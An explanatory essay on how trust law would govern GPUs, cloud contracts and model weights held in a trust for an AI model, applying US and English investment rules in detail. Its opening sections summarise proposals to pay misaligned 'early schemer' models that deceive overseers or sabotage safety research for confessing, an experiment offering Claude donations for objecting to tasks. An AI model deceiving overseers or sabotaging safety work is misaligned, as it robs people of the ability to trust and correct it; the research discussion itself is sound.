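# Trustee investment duties over compute, hardware and other wasting assets held for an AI model

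## What a trust for an AI model might hold, and the rules its trustee works under

A trust is an arrangement in which a person or company, the trustee, owns property but must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. In 2025 several AI safety researchers proposed paying AI models for their cooperation through trusts or similar bodies. The people in charge would hold money on a model's behalf and might spend some of it on compute, the computing power used to run or train AI models. Hardware loses value and cloud contracts run out, whereas the law on how trustees invest developed mostly around shares, bonds and land. No court appears to have ruled on a trust of this kind, so where the settled rules don't cover a question, the trustee's duties have to be argued by analogy.

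### Why anyone would hold property for a model

AI models are not legal persons, so they cannot own money or machines, or sue a developer that breaks a promise to them. A developer that offers a model a million dollars for its honest help could keep the money, and the model has reason to expect that. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of the safety organisation Redwood Research points out that developers have a particular incentive to trick models into revealing their faults. Developers also routinely place models in simulated situations without telling them. An offer is more credible once the developer no longer controls the money.

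Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris built a scheme on that idea in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025). The scheme is for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, which is still too weak to have a real chance of seizing power. Such a model could be very useful if it chose to show how it deceives its overseers, report security holes it has found, or stop sabotaging safety research. In exchange, the developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that model's interests. A board of trustees would decide with the model how to spend it, so long as the spending did no harm. Suggested uses include computing power for the model to reflect on its own values, gifts to causes it favours and, much later, running copies of the model in a datacentre.

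Most of the money would stay invested for a long time. The three expect to keep it in escrow until society has come safely through the transition to advanced AI and investigators with better tools can check whether the model kept its agreement. Smaller sums could go out earlier, as partial checks come in. They concede that waiting does not suit a model with a strong preference for spending now. The trustee would therefore have to invest without a fixed end date for a payment that may never fall due, and might also receive early requests for computing time, which cannot be stored. The foundation would also have to preserve the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and is needed to run it) and records of what the model said and did, because the later investigation may depend on them.

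Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, also from 2025, would instead have the developer sign ordinary contracts with individuals the model trusts, each of whom promises the model to spend the proceeds as it asks. Courts would enforce the contracts, but the promises to the model would have no legal force. A trust is meant to make that kind of commitment enforceable.

It is uncertain whether property influences a model's behaviour. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid out $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on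 model welfare. The experiment is thin support for the idea that a fund itself persuades a model, though it does show that people can make such a promise and keep it.

Some proposals do without a trustee. An AI agent can operate a cryptocurrency wallet through software, with no human approving each payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, calls it a misconception that this makes the agent independent, since its operators can still shut down the model or the machines it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would transact using cryptographic credentials backed by a public registry. An A-corp, a new kind of legal person, would fill the role that a human board has in the Redwood proposal.

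The closest thing to a working example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist and web designer Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The Information reported that the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. Traders then created a joke cryptocurrency in response to its posts, and Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, values the bot's allotted tokens at over a million dollars. Ayrey initially managed the wallet himself and promised to move it to a "trust or similar", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. In January 2025 he announced that a foundation now existed to manage the wallet and the bot's intellectual property, and that it had the money to buy equipment such as GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI models run. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed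 off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) relays Ayrey's post but gives no jurisdiction, legal form or names of trustees, so the foundation's existence rests on his word, though the money is better documented. No trust or foundation is publicly confirmed to hold compute for a model.

### How a trust works without a beneficiary

The settlor is the person or company that puts property into a trust, which here would usually be an AI developer or a donor. The trustee becomes the legal owner of the property and must use it as the trust requires. In an ordinary family trust, the trustee owes this duty to beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee steals the money or invests it foolishly. An AI model cannot be a beneficiary because it cannot hold rights or bring a claim.

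American law avoids this problem with the purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no human beneficiary. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute whose section 409 permits such trusts. The Arizona Legislature's version, *14-10409. Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, lets a settlor create a trust for any valid noncharitable purpose. The trust document may appoint an enforcer, who can hold the trustee to the terms in court. If it appoints nobody, the court does. The trustee may apply the property only to its intended use, except for any surplus that a court finds the purpose does not need.

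Arizona lets such a trust run for 90 years. The Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/409* allows 21 years, after which whatever is left goes where the trust document directs or, if it is silent, to the settlor "if then living", a phrase that fits a company badly. This rule could also seriously damage a deal with a model, because a developer that stood to recover the unspent money after 21 years would have a reason to hope for delay, and the escrow that Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris describe has no end date. A careful settlor would name another recipient or choose another state. Section 409 leaves open whether "furthering the interests of an AI model" counts as a valid purpose, though nothing in its wording excludes it.

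The lack of a beneficiary affects investment as well as enforcement. American investment rules assume a beneficiary whose needs the trustee can find out. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, the model statute on trust investment, appears with its official comments in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995). Under the Act, the trustee owes a duty "to the beneficiaries" and must invest solely in their interest. The drafters illustrate suitable risk by comparing a trust for an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a rich young heir. A model has no age, household budget or tax bracket. Its trustee has to judge the tolerable risk from the trust's purpose alone, considering how much the trust has committed to pay, when payment might fall due, and how bad a shortfall would be.

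Consent is another difficulty. Beneficiaries who are legally capable and properly informed can excuse a trustee from a rule, as the 1994 act recognises. In a purpose trust, nobody clearly has that power, because the model's agreement has no legal effect and an enforcer's power to forgive a breach probably depends on the trust document. A trustee who wants to do something unusual, such as putting a large share of the fund into hardware, should therefore make sure the document permits it from the start.

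A trust with a single purpose avoids a conflict between beneficiaries that is common in family trusts. In many of those trusts, one beneficiary receives the income for life and another takes the capital afterwards. Property that earns well while it wears out favours the first at the expense of the second, and the trustee has to be fair to both. The trustee of a single-purpose trust may still have to choose between computing time for the model today and in twenty years, but that is a choice about how best to serve the purpose, and the duty of impartiality does not obviously govern it.

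### Compute as trust property

In law, a wasting asset is property that loses value or runs out through use or the passage of time. Mines, leases and patents are traditional examples. A trustee can receive compute in three forms, and each wastes differently.

GPUs wear out and become obsolete. Their fans, memory and power components fail, particularly under constant load, and someone has to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs. When a newer chip does the same work with less electricity, customers will pay less to rent the old one even if it runs perfectly. Leaving a GPU in its box slows the wear but not the obsolescence. It also wastes capacity, because providers rent out compute by the GPU-hour (the use of one GPU for one hour), and unused hours can't be sold later.

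A cloud contract gives the trust a right to use someone else's machines. It may be prepaid credit with an expiry date or a committed-spend contract, under which the customer must pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service. The trustee knows in advance when this right will end, but not how long a GPU will remain useful. However, a committed-spend contract is partly a debt. A foundation that takes one over from a developer may have to pay for computing time that the model has not requested and the trustees have not yet agreed to release.

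A model's weights do not wear out, and a copy made ten years from now would match the original exactly. But they last only while someone pays to store them, and they are useful only while someone has machines and software that can run them. They might have no market value, for instance if the developer keeps the intellectual property and forbids any sale, but the trust could hardly do without them. If the file is lost, the model can no longer be run, and the investigators who were to judge its conduct lose much of their evidence. Sometimes the trust will not hold the file and will have only the developer's promise to preserve it.

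A trust that holds any of these assets would also need a reserve fund of money and securities to pay its future costs. In the Redwood proposal, this fund is most of the donation. The 1994 act covers both the reserve fund and the other assets. It lists "tangible and intangible personal property" among the things a portfolio may include, which is broad enough to cover machines, contract rights and, very likely, a file of weights.

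### The prudent investor rule

The prudent investor rule requires a trustee to invest with reasonable care, skill and caution, judged across the whole portfolio and in light of the trust's purposes. It developed from *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 Massachusetts case that told trustees to manage money as people of prudence and intelligence manage their own, seeking lasting investments rather than speculating. In the 1940s, the American Bankers Association drafted a model statute to spread this "prudent man" standard (Langbein 2007). Begleiter, in *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, finds that the fundamentals of the standard changed little until 1990, when a new Restatement (an influential summary of American case law) recast it. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994, and nearly every state has since adopted it or something close to it.

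Courts used to judge each investment separately. Some states published lists of approved investments, courts treated whole categories as improper, and a trustee could be liable for one bad holding in an otherwise healthy fund. The 1994 act abolished the forbidden categories, so a trustee may now buy any kind of property. A court must assess each decision as part of an overall strategy with risk and return suited to the trust.

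A hypothetical $10 million fund holds $9 million in shares and bonds and $1 million in GPUs. Over a year, the securities gain 6%, or $540,000, and the GPUs lose 40% of their resale value, or $400,000. Under the older approach, the trustee has to explain the $400,000 loss, but judged as a whole, the fund has gained $140,000.

The gain does not excuse the loss, although the Uniform Law Commissioners, who drafted the act, come close to suggesting that it does. In a summary that accompanied Ryan's *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321* (1998) in Alaska, they write that the act measures a trustee's performance by all the assets together. But compliance depends on the facts at the time of the decision, without hindsight, and the statute that the Florida House of Representatives publishes calls the rule "a test of conduct and not of resulting performance". A court would therefore ask whether putting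 a tenth of this fund into GPUs was sensible on the day the trustee did it. The drafters had in mind investments that might fail, such as shares in a new company. A GPU is practically certain to be worth less in a few years, so a trustee who buys one needs a reason other than resale, either the rent it will earn or the use the model will make of it.

Which portfolio the court looks at also matters. According to the drafters' comment, "portfolio" means the entire trust estate. If a foundation holds earmarked donations for five models, and each donation is legally a separate trust, the trustee cannot justify heavy spending on hardware for one model by pointing to the bonds it holds for the other four. This is an inference from the comment, and no case has tested it on facts like these.

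Nearly all of this is a default. The Maine Legislature text lets the settlor expand, restrict or eliminate the rule, and it protects a trustee who reasonably relies on the trust's terms. A developer setting up a trust could therefore allow the trustee to hold GPUs, or require the trustee to keep the weights whatever the cost. But someone who is made trustee because they claim special skills must use them, so a specialist in AI infrastructure would face a higher standard on hardware than a family friend.

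The act applies to trusts, and to foundations only if they take the form of a trust. Many states placed charitable corporations under a separate statute, according to a New York trust company's chart in the papers with Ryan's bill. A 2006 act has since replaced that statute almost everywhere. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose a foundation with trustees but don't specify its legal form, and they doubt that the United States is the ideal place for it. The US uniform acts are the main body of law considered here, and English law is the chief contrast. English trustees work to a similar investment standard under the Trustee Act 2000, which requires them to consider whether investments suit the trust and whether the trust needs to diversify. The greater obstacle in England is setting up the trust at all, because courts there refuse to uphold a noncharitable trust that has no human beneficiary,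 with narrow exceptions such as trusts for the care of particular animals or graves. A developer there would probably have to use a company, a charity or the law of another country.

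## Sorting the assets into investments and things held for use

A trustee first has to decide why the trust is keeping a piece of compute. One GPU might run the model that the settlor set up the trust to serve, while an identical one sits in a warehouse until the trustee can sell it. Only the price it might fetch can justify keeping the stored GPU. The GPU in use will lose most of its value too, but that loss alone doesn't show that the trustee was wrong to buy it, just as wear on a school's desks doesn't show that the governors were wrong to buy them. The trustee has to show that the model needed the GPU and that the trust paid a sensible price for it.

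The working GPU is an asset held for use, meaning property the trust keeps to carry out its purpose rather than for financial return. American and English law both recognise such property, but their rules differ so much that a purchase that is merely questionable under one may be unauthorised under the other.

### Special value to the trust's purposes

Section 2 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (UPIA) lists eight circumstances for trustees to consider when they invest or manage trust property. Seven are standard financial considerations, such as inflation, tax, expected total return and the need for ready cash. The eighth, section 2(c)(8) of the uniform text, is "an asset's special relationship or special value, if any," to the trust's purposes or to a beneficiary, in the wording of the Maine Legislature's *LD 921*. Typical examples are a family farm or a house that a widow wants to stay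 in.

A rough test for this factor is whether the same sum in cash would serve the purpose equally well. It always would for shares, but not for a model's weights, because no amount of money replaces a lost file. GPUs fall somewhere between. Another GPU of the same type would do the job, and the trustee can often rent one by the hour, so a GPU's special value comes from its current work and ends with it. The case for owning one is stronger if the trust document requires the model to run on machines that the developer does not control.

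A trustee must consider this factor, but the act gives it no particular weight, and the asset still counts as part of the portfolio. The factor also bears on whether the trustee must diversify. The trustee must make a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts, including whether the machine runs the model, which the trustee could confirm from usage logs.

In the earlier example of a $10 million fund, the GPUs lost $400,000 of resale value in a year. If they ran the model throughout, the trustee can treat the $400,000 as part of the cost of a year's computing and compare it with the cost of renting the same hours. If they sat idle, the trust got nothing in return for the loss, and the trustee can't rely on section 2(c)(8).

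### Program-related assets in charity law

American charity law goes further and excludes property held for use from its investment statute, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA) of 2006. The act's duties do not cover "program-related assets", which the Minnesota Attorney General's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* defines as assets that an institution holds primarily to accomplish a charitable purpose and not primarily for investment.

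The word "primarily" allows some income. A law firm's note, *Understanding UPMIFA Fiduciary Issues with Mission Related Investing*, repeats the Uniform Law Commission's example of a community foundation that keeps a fund for very small loans to businesses in neglected neighbourhoods. Borrowers repay the loans, but the foundation makes them to help the neighbourhoods.

North Carolina's version, which UniCourt publishes with the official comments, has a shorter definition, "An asset held by an institution not primarily for investment," which leaves out the charitable purpose. Read literally, it would cover GPUs that an institution bought without a purpose and never used. A settlor who wants to borrow the idea for a trust document should copy the longer wording, because it requires the asset to serve the institution's purpose.

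UPMIFA's exclusion for program-related assets can serve only as an analogy, because the act would not govern most trusts for an AI model. The *Utah Code* defines an institutional fund as one that an institution holds exclusively for charitable purposes, and a trust under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code is noncharitable by definition. Utah also excludes a fund that an outside trustee holds for an institution, so even a charitable trust might fall outside the act if a bank served as trustee. More importantly, UPIA has no matching exclusion, so the trustee of a noncharitable trust cannot escape the prudent investor rule by calling a server program-related. The trustee can argue that legislatures have accepted, for charities, that financial return is the wrong measure of property in use, and that a court should read section 2(c)(8) of UPIA in that light. The argument seems good, but nobody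 has tried it on hardware. A settlor can avoid the question by writing the exclusion into the trust, since the prudent investor rule is a default.

### When English law counts a purchase as an investment

English judges have drawn the same line in charity cases. In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), the Bishop of Oxford challenged the investment policy of the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's endowment. Sir Donald Nicholls distinguished property that trustees hold for functional purposes from property they hold to generate money. His starting point, that trustees should seek the maximum return consistent with commercial prudence, applies only to the second kind. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, gives a village hall as an example of functional property in its recommendations, *Social Investment by Charities* (2014). The charity's trustees keep the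 hall because people use it, so they aren't expected to compare its yield with a bond's.

In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022), Mr Justice Green restated the principle that charity trustees' overarching duty is to further the trust's purposes. When they invest, they normally do this by maximising returns, but they make programme-related investments under separate powers.

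Those separate powers may cause problems for a trustee buying hardware. Property that is not subject to the duty to maximise returns may also fall outside the power to invest, and the trustee then needs some other authority to buy it.

Section 3 of the *Trustee Act 2000* lets a trustee make any kind of investment that an outright owner could make. Parliament did not define "investment", but according to the government's notes on the Act, the power covers investing in a way the trustee expects to produce an income or a capital return. The Law Commission's *Social Investment by Charities Consultation* (2014) traces how the meaning of the word has widened. In the older cases an investment had to produce income, and Mr Justice Lawrence took roughly that view in *Re Wragg* (1919). Courts now accept that an asset can be an investment if it produces no income but grows in value.

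Courts have been less willing to treat purchases for use as investments. In *Re Power* (1947), the court held that a will authorising the trustee to invest in land did not authorise buying a home for the person entitled to the income for life, according to ICLR's *In Re Power Public Trustee v Hastings*. Watt (2021), in *Equity & Trusts Law Directions*, quotes the judge's distinction between buying a property for its income and buying it "for the sake of occupying it". He also cites a later ruling, *Re Peczenik's Settlement*, that property acquired "merely for use and enjoyment" is not an investment. He thinks the 2000 act allows the purchase of a house, because a house will probably rise in value, but finds it unclear whether the act covers assets whose only benefits are in kind.

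A server is much more like a car than like the house. The practitioners' text *Underhill & Hayton*, which the Law Commission quotes, says that trustees are not investing when they buy a depreciating car for a beneficiary's use or depreciating contents for a villa. These are about the closest examples to a GPU in English authority.

The Law Commission's view is that trustees can rely on a power to invest only if they expect back more than they put in. Two English tax cases support this. A housing society whose low-rent homes would make a profit over time was holding investments, but another society, whose homes made no profit and would last only 30 to 40 years, was not. In a 1997 appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council took a wider view. It held that people who bought homes in a retirement village, knowing that they might get back only part of the price, had made an investment, because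 the years of living there were part of the return. By that reasoning, a trust that buys a server, runs the model on it for three years and resells it at a loss has also made an investment. But the Privy Council was interpreting a securities statute, not a trustee's power to invest.

Land is an exception. Section 8 of the 2000 act lets trustees buy land in the United Kingdom as an investment, for a beneficiary to occupy, or "for any other reason". In a 2011 judgment, the court accepted that trustees could have sold a cottage and bought another for a beneficiary to live in if a clause in the will had not prevented it. No similar provision covers movable goods. A trustee could therefore have clear statutory power to buy a datacentre building but doubtful power to buy the servers inside it.

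The trustee might rely instead on the power to spend. Charity trustees have one, express or implied, and a trustee for any other valid purpose must be able to spend money on that purpose. Renting computing time for the model is clearly spending, but buying a machine to own and later resell is less clearly so, because the trust should get some of the money back. The Law Commission sees no objection to spending of that kind, and thinks charity trustees can combine their powers to spend and to invest in a single transaction, but it concedes that some lawyers disagree. In 2016 Parliament settled the matter for charities by giving them a statutory power to make social investments, which are meant both to further the charity's purposes directly and to bring a financial return. It gave noncharitable trusts no equivalent power.

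An English-law trustee should therefore ask for an express power to buy, lease, maintain and replace hardware for the model's use, whether or not the trustee expects a profit. A general clause allowing anything "necessary or expedient" is less safe. The housing association in *Rosemary Simmons* (1986) had such a clause, but the court held that it could not guarantee a developer's loan, even though the development would have served its objects. The Law Commission doubts the reasoning and would confine the case to its facts. Even so, a trustee without specific authority would be unwise to guarantee a hosting company's debts in return for the company running the model. A trustee who exceeds the power may have to repay the trust's loss personally, and will often still be bound by the contract with the supplier.

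### A working test for compute

A trustee can combine these authorities into a three-step test for compute and apply it to each asset, although no court or statute has combined them this way.

1. Name a task that the trust document calls for. If the asset performs that task now, or will by a date the trustee can support with evidence, and the trust holds no more of it than the task needs, it is held for use.
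2. If it fails the first step, forecast its income and resale value and subtract every cost. If the result is a gain, at a risk the trust can bear, the asset belongs in the reserve fund.
3. Anything left over is a speculative holding. The trustee is keeping it in the hope that the model will want it or that its price will rise.

The third label is a warning, not a prohibition, because UPIA abolished the old list of improper investments. In its guide to the act, from about 2006, the law firm Stimmel Law argues that prudent trustees do not buy or keep assets at prices where the risk of loss outweighs the chance of gain. It contrasts them with private investors who buy because a price has been rising. A trustee who cannot write down a better reason than hope for a speculative holding should sell it, or not buy it.

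Some assets are held both as investments and for use. Britain's tax authority gives the example, repeated by the Law Commission, of a charity that puts £25,000 into a project paying 2% when the market pays 5%. The £500 a year is what £10,000 would earn at the market rate, so the trustees can treat £10,000 as invested and £15,000 as spent on the charity's work, provided they would have been willing to give £15,000 away. The Law Commission finds such calculations artificial, partly because the good a charity does rarely has a price. The method works better here because computing time has a price.

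Suppose a trust pays £100,000 for a server, gives half its hours to the model and rents out the rest. The trustee expects £66,000 from rent and eventual resale, after all running costs. If the reserve fund needs a 10% return over that period, the trustee can treat £60,000 of the purchase as an investment and the other £40,000 as the price of the model's half. The trustee can then check whether the same hours would cost more or less than £40,000 elsewhere.

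An asset can also change category when its use changes. A server that ran the model last year is no longer held for use if the model has moved to a newer machine. English trustees must review their investments from time to time under section 4 of the 2000 act, and it would make sense to check each asset's category during that review.

### The test applied to five assets

A server that runs the model is held for use if it is about the right size. A machine with eight GPUs offers 70,080 GPU-hours a year. If the model uses 7,000 of them, nine tenths of the capacity does not serve the trust's purpose. That might be excusable, because a large model can need all eight GPUs at once even to answer a short question, so the 7,000 GPU-hours may be 875 hours of the whole machine. The trustee should still be able to explain why the trust owns a server it needs for about five weeks a year.

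Idle spare GPUs are harder to classify, and the answer depends mostly on how many there are. One or two kept to replace failed parts in the model's server are held for use, like a spare tyre. Another twenty still in their boxes are not held for use. They also fail the second step, because they earn no rent and the trustee has good reason to expect their price to fall, so they are a speculative holding. Evidence of a coming shortage or a dated plan to run the model on a larger scale could change that classification, but a general belief that compute is valuable would not be enough.

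Prepaid cloud credits are held for use only to the extent that the model will use them before they expire. They are trust property, since "asset" in the English act includes any right or interest, but they pay no income and the trust often cannot resell them. A discount can hide the loss on unused credit. If the trust pays $80,000 for $100,000 of credit and the model uses only half before the expiry date, the trust has paid $80,000 for $50,000 of computing. The model must use 80% of the credit for the trust to match the undiscounted price. Credit beyond any realistic need is a speculative holding that becomes worthless when it expires.

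Stored weights are the clearest example of an asset held for use. The trust needs the file both to run the model and as evidence, but it would look absurd as an investment because it costs money to store and earns nothing. It is more like the village hall than any of the trust's other assets are. The backup copies that make the file's survival likely are also held for use, but this doesn't justify unlimited spending on storage.

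GPUs that the trust rents to strangers belong in the reserve fund if the rent is expected to more than make up for their loss in value. Say the trust buys a GPU for $30,000, earns $11,000 a year after costs for three years and resells it for $4,000. It receives $37,000 and gains $7,000. If it earns only $8,000 a year after costs, it receives $28,000 and loses $2,000. A trustee who could foresee the lower rent had no investment reason to buy the GPU. The trustee also could not justify the purchase as equipment held for the model's use, because strangers use the GPU, even if they use it for AI work.

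A trust meant to reward a model for helping with safety research might also not want to rent machines to a group whose work undermines that research. In *Butler-Sloss*, which concerned charities with environmental purposes, Mr Justice Green held that trustees may exclude investments that conflict with their charity's purposes after weighing how likely and serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. By analogy, a trustee could turn away such a group and accept a somewhat lower rent.

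### Whether the label excuses imprudence

A trustee who has overpaid for hardware could call it "held for use" and claim that nobody may ask about the loss. Trustees' intentions affect what counts as an investment, and an intention is easy to assert afterwards.

The worry is partly justified in charity law. The Maine Legislature's bill summary *LD 1402* lists the duties UPMIFA places on those who manage a charity's funds, including ordinary prudence, reasonable costs, checking the facts and judging each asset within the portfolio. Those duties don't cover program-related assets. English charity trustees also have more discretion when they spend than when they invest. The Law Commission finds that their discretion over spending is wide, with no duty to consider particular factors or take advice. A court will not intervene merely because their deliberations fell short of the highest standard.

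Labeling an asset as held for use helps a trustee less in the United States. In a noncharitable trust, UPIA covers the server whatever it is called, so the duties of care, skill and caution still apply. The Uniform Trust Code adds duties unrelated to investment. An outline published by the Colorado Bar Association lists them, including loyalty, prudent administration, costs, the protection of trust property and record-keeping. A trustee who pays $60,000 for a server that other suppliers sell for $40,000 has incurred an unreasonable cost, whatever the machine is for. A trustee who leaves the only copy of the weights on a single disk has failed to protect trust property. And because section 409 confines the property to its intended use, a trustee who lets a friend's company run jobs on the model's server has breached the trust even if the server is unharmed.

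English law also sets minimum standards for trustees' conduct. In *Scott v National Trust* (1998), the judge said that trustees must act in good faith, responsibly and reasonably, and must inform themselves before they decide, which quite often means consulting experts. This is slightly at odds with the Law Commission's statement that trustees have no duty to obtain advice when they spend trust money. On a cautious reading, a trustee who knows nothing about servers should consult someone with that knowledge before buying them.

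A trustee can also err by refusing to classify any asset as held for use. *Beyond PRIs*, an article in the *NYU Journal of Law & Business*, describes charities that wrongly assume every purpose-driven outlay must meet the financial standard, and so leave money idle or invest it mainly for gain. A trustee who made that mistake with a model's fund would never buy a server, because servers lose money, and might even be reluctant to pay for storing the weights.

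A trustee who classifies an asset as held for use doesn't have to show a profit on it, but does have to show that the trust's purpose required the asset, in that quantity and at that price. Much of this is easier to check than a claim about investment strategy, because a server's logs record what ran on it and for how long. An enforcer should ask for the reason the trustee wrote down on the day of purchase and compare it with those logs.

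## Checking title, contracts and hosting when the trustee takes over

A new trustee has to find out what the trust actually received, because calling a server "held for use" achieves little if a lender can repossess it or the data centre still takes instructions from the developer. Section 701 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a person whom the settlor has named as trustee start this work before accepting the office, by inspecting the property for possible liabilities. A cloud contract with two years of minimum payments left, for example, is best read at that stage.

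### How long the first review may take

Under section 4 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee must review the trust's assets within a reasonable time after taking office or receiving them, decide which to keep, and carry out those decisions. The act doesn't define a reasonable time. According to the official comment in the Colorado Code's *Duties at Inception of Trusteeship* (2022), the 1959 Restatement ordinarily accepted any time within a year, though a year could be too long in some cases and too short in others. The 1992 Restatement dropped that rule of thumb, and what counts as reasonable now depends on everything that affects the asset and the trust.

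Dates matter most for compute. A year would be far too long to take to review $200,000 of cloud credit that expires in 90 days, but might be acceptable for a file of weights stored in two secure places. A sensible trustee would spend the first week listing every expiry, renewal and payment date, then work through the assets in date order. The duty to review begins again whenever the trust receives something new. It also applies to a successor trustee, who can't assume that the last trustee checked, and to property that was suitable at first but no longer is.

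The trustee's duty to verify facts extends to ownership and value. The drafters' comment in the Maine Legislature text gives audit reports and records of title as examples of what to examine, and cites *Estate of Collins*, a 1977 California case. The trustees in that case lent money on a junior mortgage over undeveloped land. They got no appraisal and relied on an unaudited financial statement, and the court held them liable for the loss. A trustee who accepts the developer's spreadsheet of GPUs without having anyone inspect the hardware takes much the same risk.

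### Control, separation and records

Section 809 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000) requires a trustee to take reasonable steps to control and protect trust property. Under the official comment, this normally means taking physical possession of movable goods. Few trustees have a room with enough power and cooling for a rack of servers, so they need other ways to control the hardware. The hosting agreement should be in the trustee's name, the data centre should admit only people on the trustee's list, and an engineer should change every administrator password on the day of transfer. Otherwise, a former employee of the developer who still has an old password could erase the servers even though the trust owns them.

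The trustee may delegate the technical work, but section 807 requires care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and checking performance from time to time. A trustee who takes that care is not liable for what the agent then does. Giving a contractor the passwords and never asking for a report would not meet this standard.

Section 810 requires adequate records and forbids a trustee to mix trust property with its own. The ban on mixing would matter a great deal if the trustee were an AI infrastructure company. Adding the trust's GPUs to its own cluster might use them more efficiently, but the trustee can't do this unless the trust document allows it. Separation also helps if the trustee goes bankrupt. The trustee's personal creditors have no claim on trust property, but someone has to be able to show which machines belong to the trust.

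The trust's interest must also appear, where feasible, in records kept by an outsider. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws considered the trustee's own books insufficient because of the risk of mistake or theft. Its comment exempts movable goods because registering them with an outsider is impractical. That makes sense for a painting in a house, but a commercial data centre usually keeps an inventory of its customers' machines by serial number, and a cautious trustee would have the trust's name entered there.

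One trustee may pool the investments of several trusts if its records clearly show each trust's share. A foundation that holds separate trusts for five models could probably buy one large server for all of them and record each trust's share. This is not certain, because the pooling provision concerns investing and the server would be held for use.

Sections 811 and 812 require the trustee to take reasonable steps to enforce the trust's claims and to make a former trustee, or anyone else who has trust property, hand it over. Suppose a developer transfers title to 64 GPUs and the data centre can find only 60. The trustee should demand the other four, but need not spend $200,000 on a lawsuit to recover $80,000 of hardware. The trustee needs to see the signed transfer, because if the developer had merely announced that it would give 64 GPUs, the trust might have no claim at all. Courts often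 refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift.

### What to check on a machine

Proof of ownership starts with an invoice and a bill of sale whose serial numbers match those on the equipment. A developer may have leased its servers, in which case it had no title to give.

Even a developer that owned its GPUs may have borrowed against them. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 using its Nvidia chips as collateral, and other firms have done the same. American lenders usually register their claim on the collateral by filing a notice in the borrower's home state, where anyone can search for it. The claim generally remains when the machine is given away, so the trust could lose its GPUs if the developer misses a loan payment. If a search finds a claim, the trustee should get the lender's written release before treating the machine as trust property. In England, the trustee would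 instead search the charges registered against the developer at Companies House.

If the developer was insolvent when it made the gift and goes bankrupt within two years, US bankruptcy law allows its creditors' representative to recover the property unless the developer received something of reasonably equivalent value. A model's help with safety research might be worth a great deal to the developer, but no court appears to have considered whether it counts as value for this purpose.

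Warranties and software licences need a separate check, because some apply only to the original buyer. The manufacturer may have to register the new owner before it will replace a failed part. Licences can also restrict where a machine runs. In 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most use in data centres, so a trust that received a rack of those cards might own the hardware but have no right to run it in a data centre with Nvidia's software.

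The data-centre agreement determines whether the machine is usable. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a buyer of a used H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run it. It adds that the firms with those facilities are largely the ones that would be selling old chips. A trustee who loses a hosting place may therefore find it hard to use or sell the machine.

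Hosting operators commonly charge for the power a customer reserves, either instead of or on top of the power it uses. A server with eight high-end GPUs can need about 10 kilowatts. At an assumed $200 a month per reserved kilowatt, the trust would pay $24,000 a year even if the model never ran. The hosting agreement may also let the operator raise the price when electricity costs rise, or keep the machines until the customer has paid its bill. The trustee should find out who pays for electricity from the date of transfer, how much notice either side must give, and whether the trust can remove its equipment during a dispute.

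The code gives trustees the power to insure trust property, and they should do so from the first day. The developer's policy may stop covering a server once the developer no longer owns it, and the operator's policy may cover the building but not customers' equipment. A property policy may also exclude data, so it might pay for a burnt disk but not the weights stored on it.

US export controls require a licence to send many advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A change of user within a foreign country can also need permission. A trustee who is based abroad or plans to move the machines should therefore get advice before signing the transfer. The rules change often. A US regulation of January 2025 would have extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

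### Cloud contracts

Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud both limit a customer's ability to transfer its contract to someone else. In their standard terms published in 2025, Amazon treated an assignment without its written consent as void. Google also required consent, except for transfers to a customer's affiliates, which are companies under common control. An independent trustee would not qualify as an affiliate because the developer doesn't control it.

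Credits could be even harder to transfer. Amazon's promotional credits expired on a stated date, and customers could not sell or transfer them. A developer with $500,000 of these credits could use them to run the model in its own account, but could not put them into a trust without a special agreement.

The standard terms also limited resale. Google barred customers from reselling its services. Amazon ran a marketplace where customers could resell one type of commitment, the standard Reserved Instance, but they could not resell a Savings Plan, which committed them to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years. Customers with Google's committed-use contracts could not cancel them and paid each month for the amount they had committed to, whether or not they used it.

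A large developer has often negotiated its own agreement, which overrides the standard one. The trustee needs that agreement and any amendments because they probably contain the minimum payment and the penalty for missing it.

A committed-spend contract can be a liability even when its prices are good. Suppose the contract requires $1.2 million a year, has two years left, and the model will use only $300,000 of computing a year. The trust would pay $2.4 million for $600,000 of computing, a net cost of $1.8 million, even if the developer had described the contract as a gift of $2.4 million in compute.

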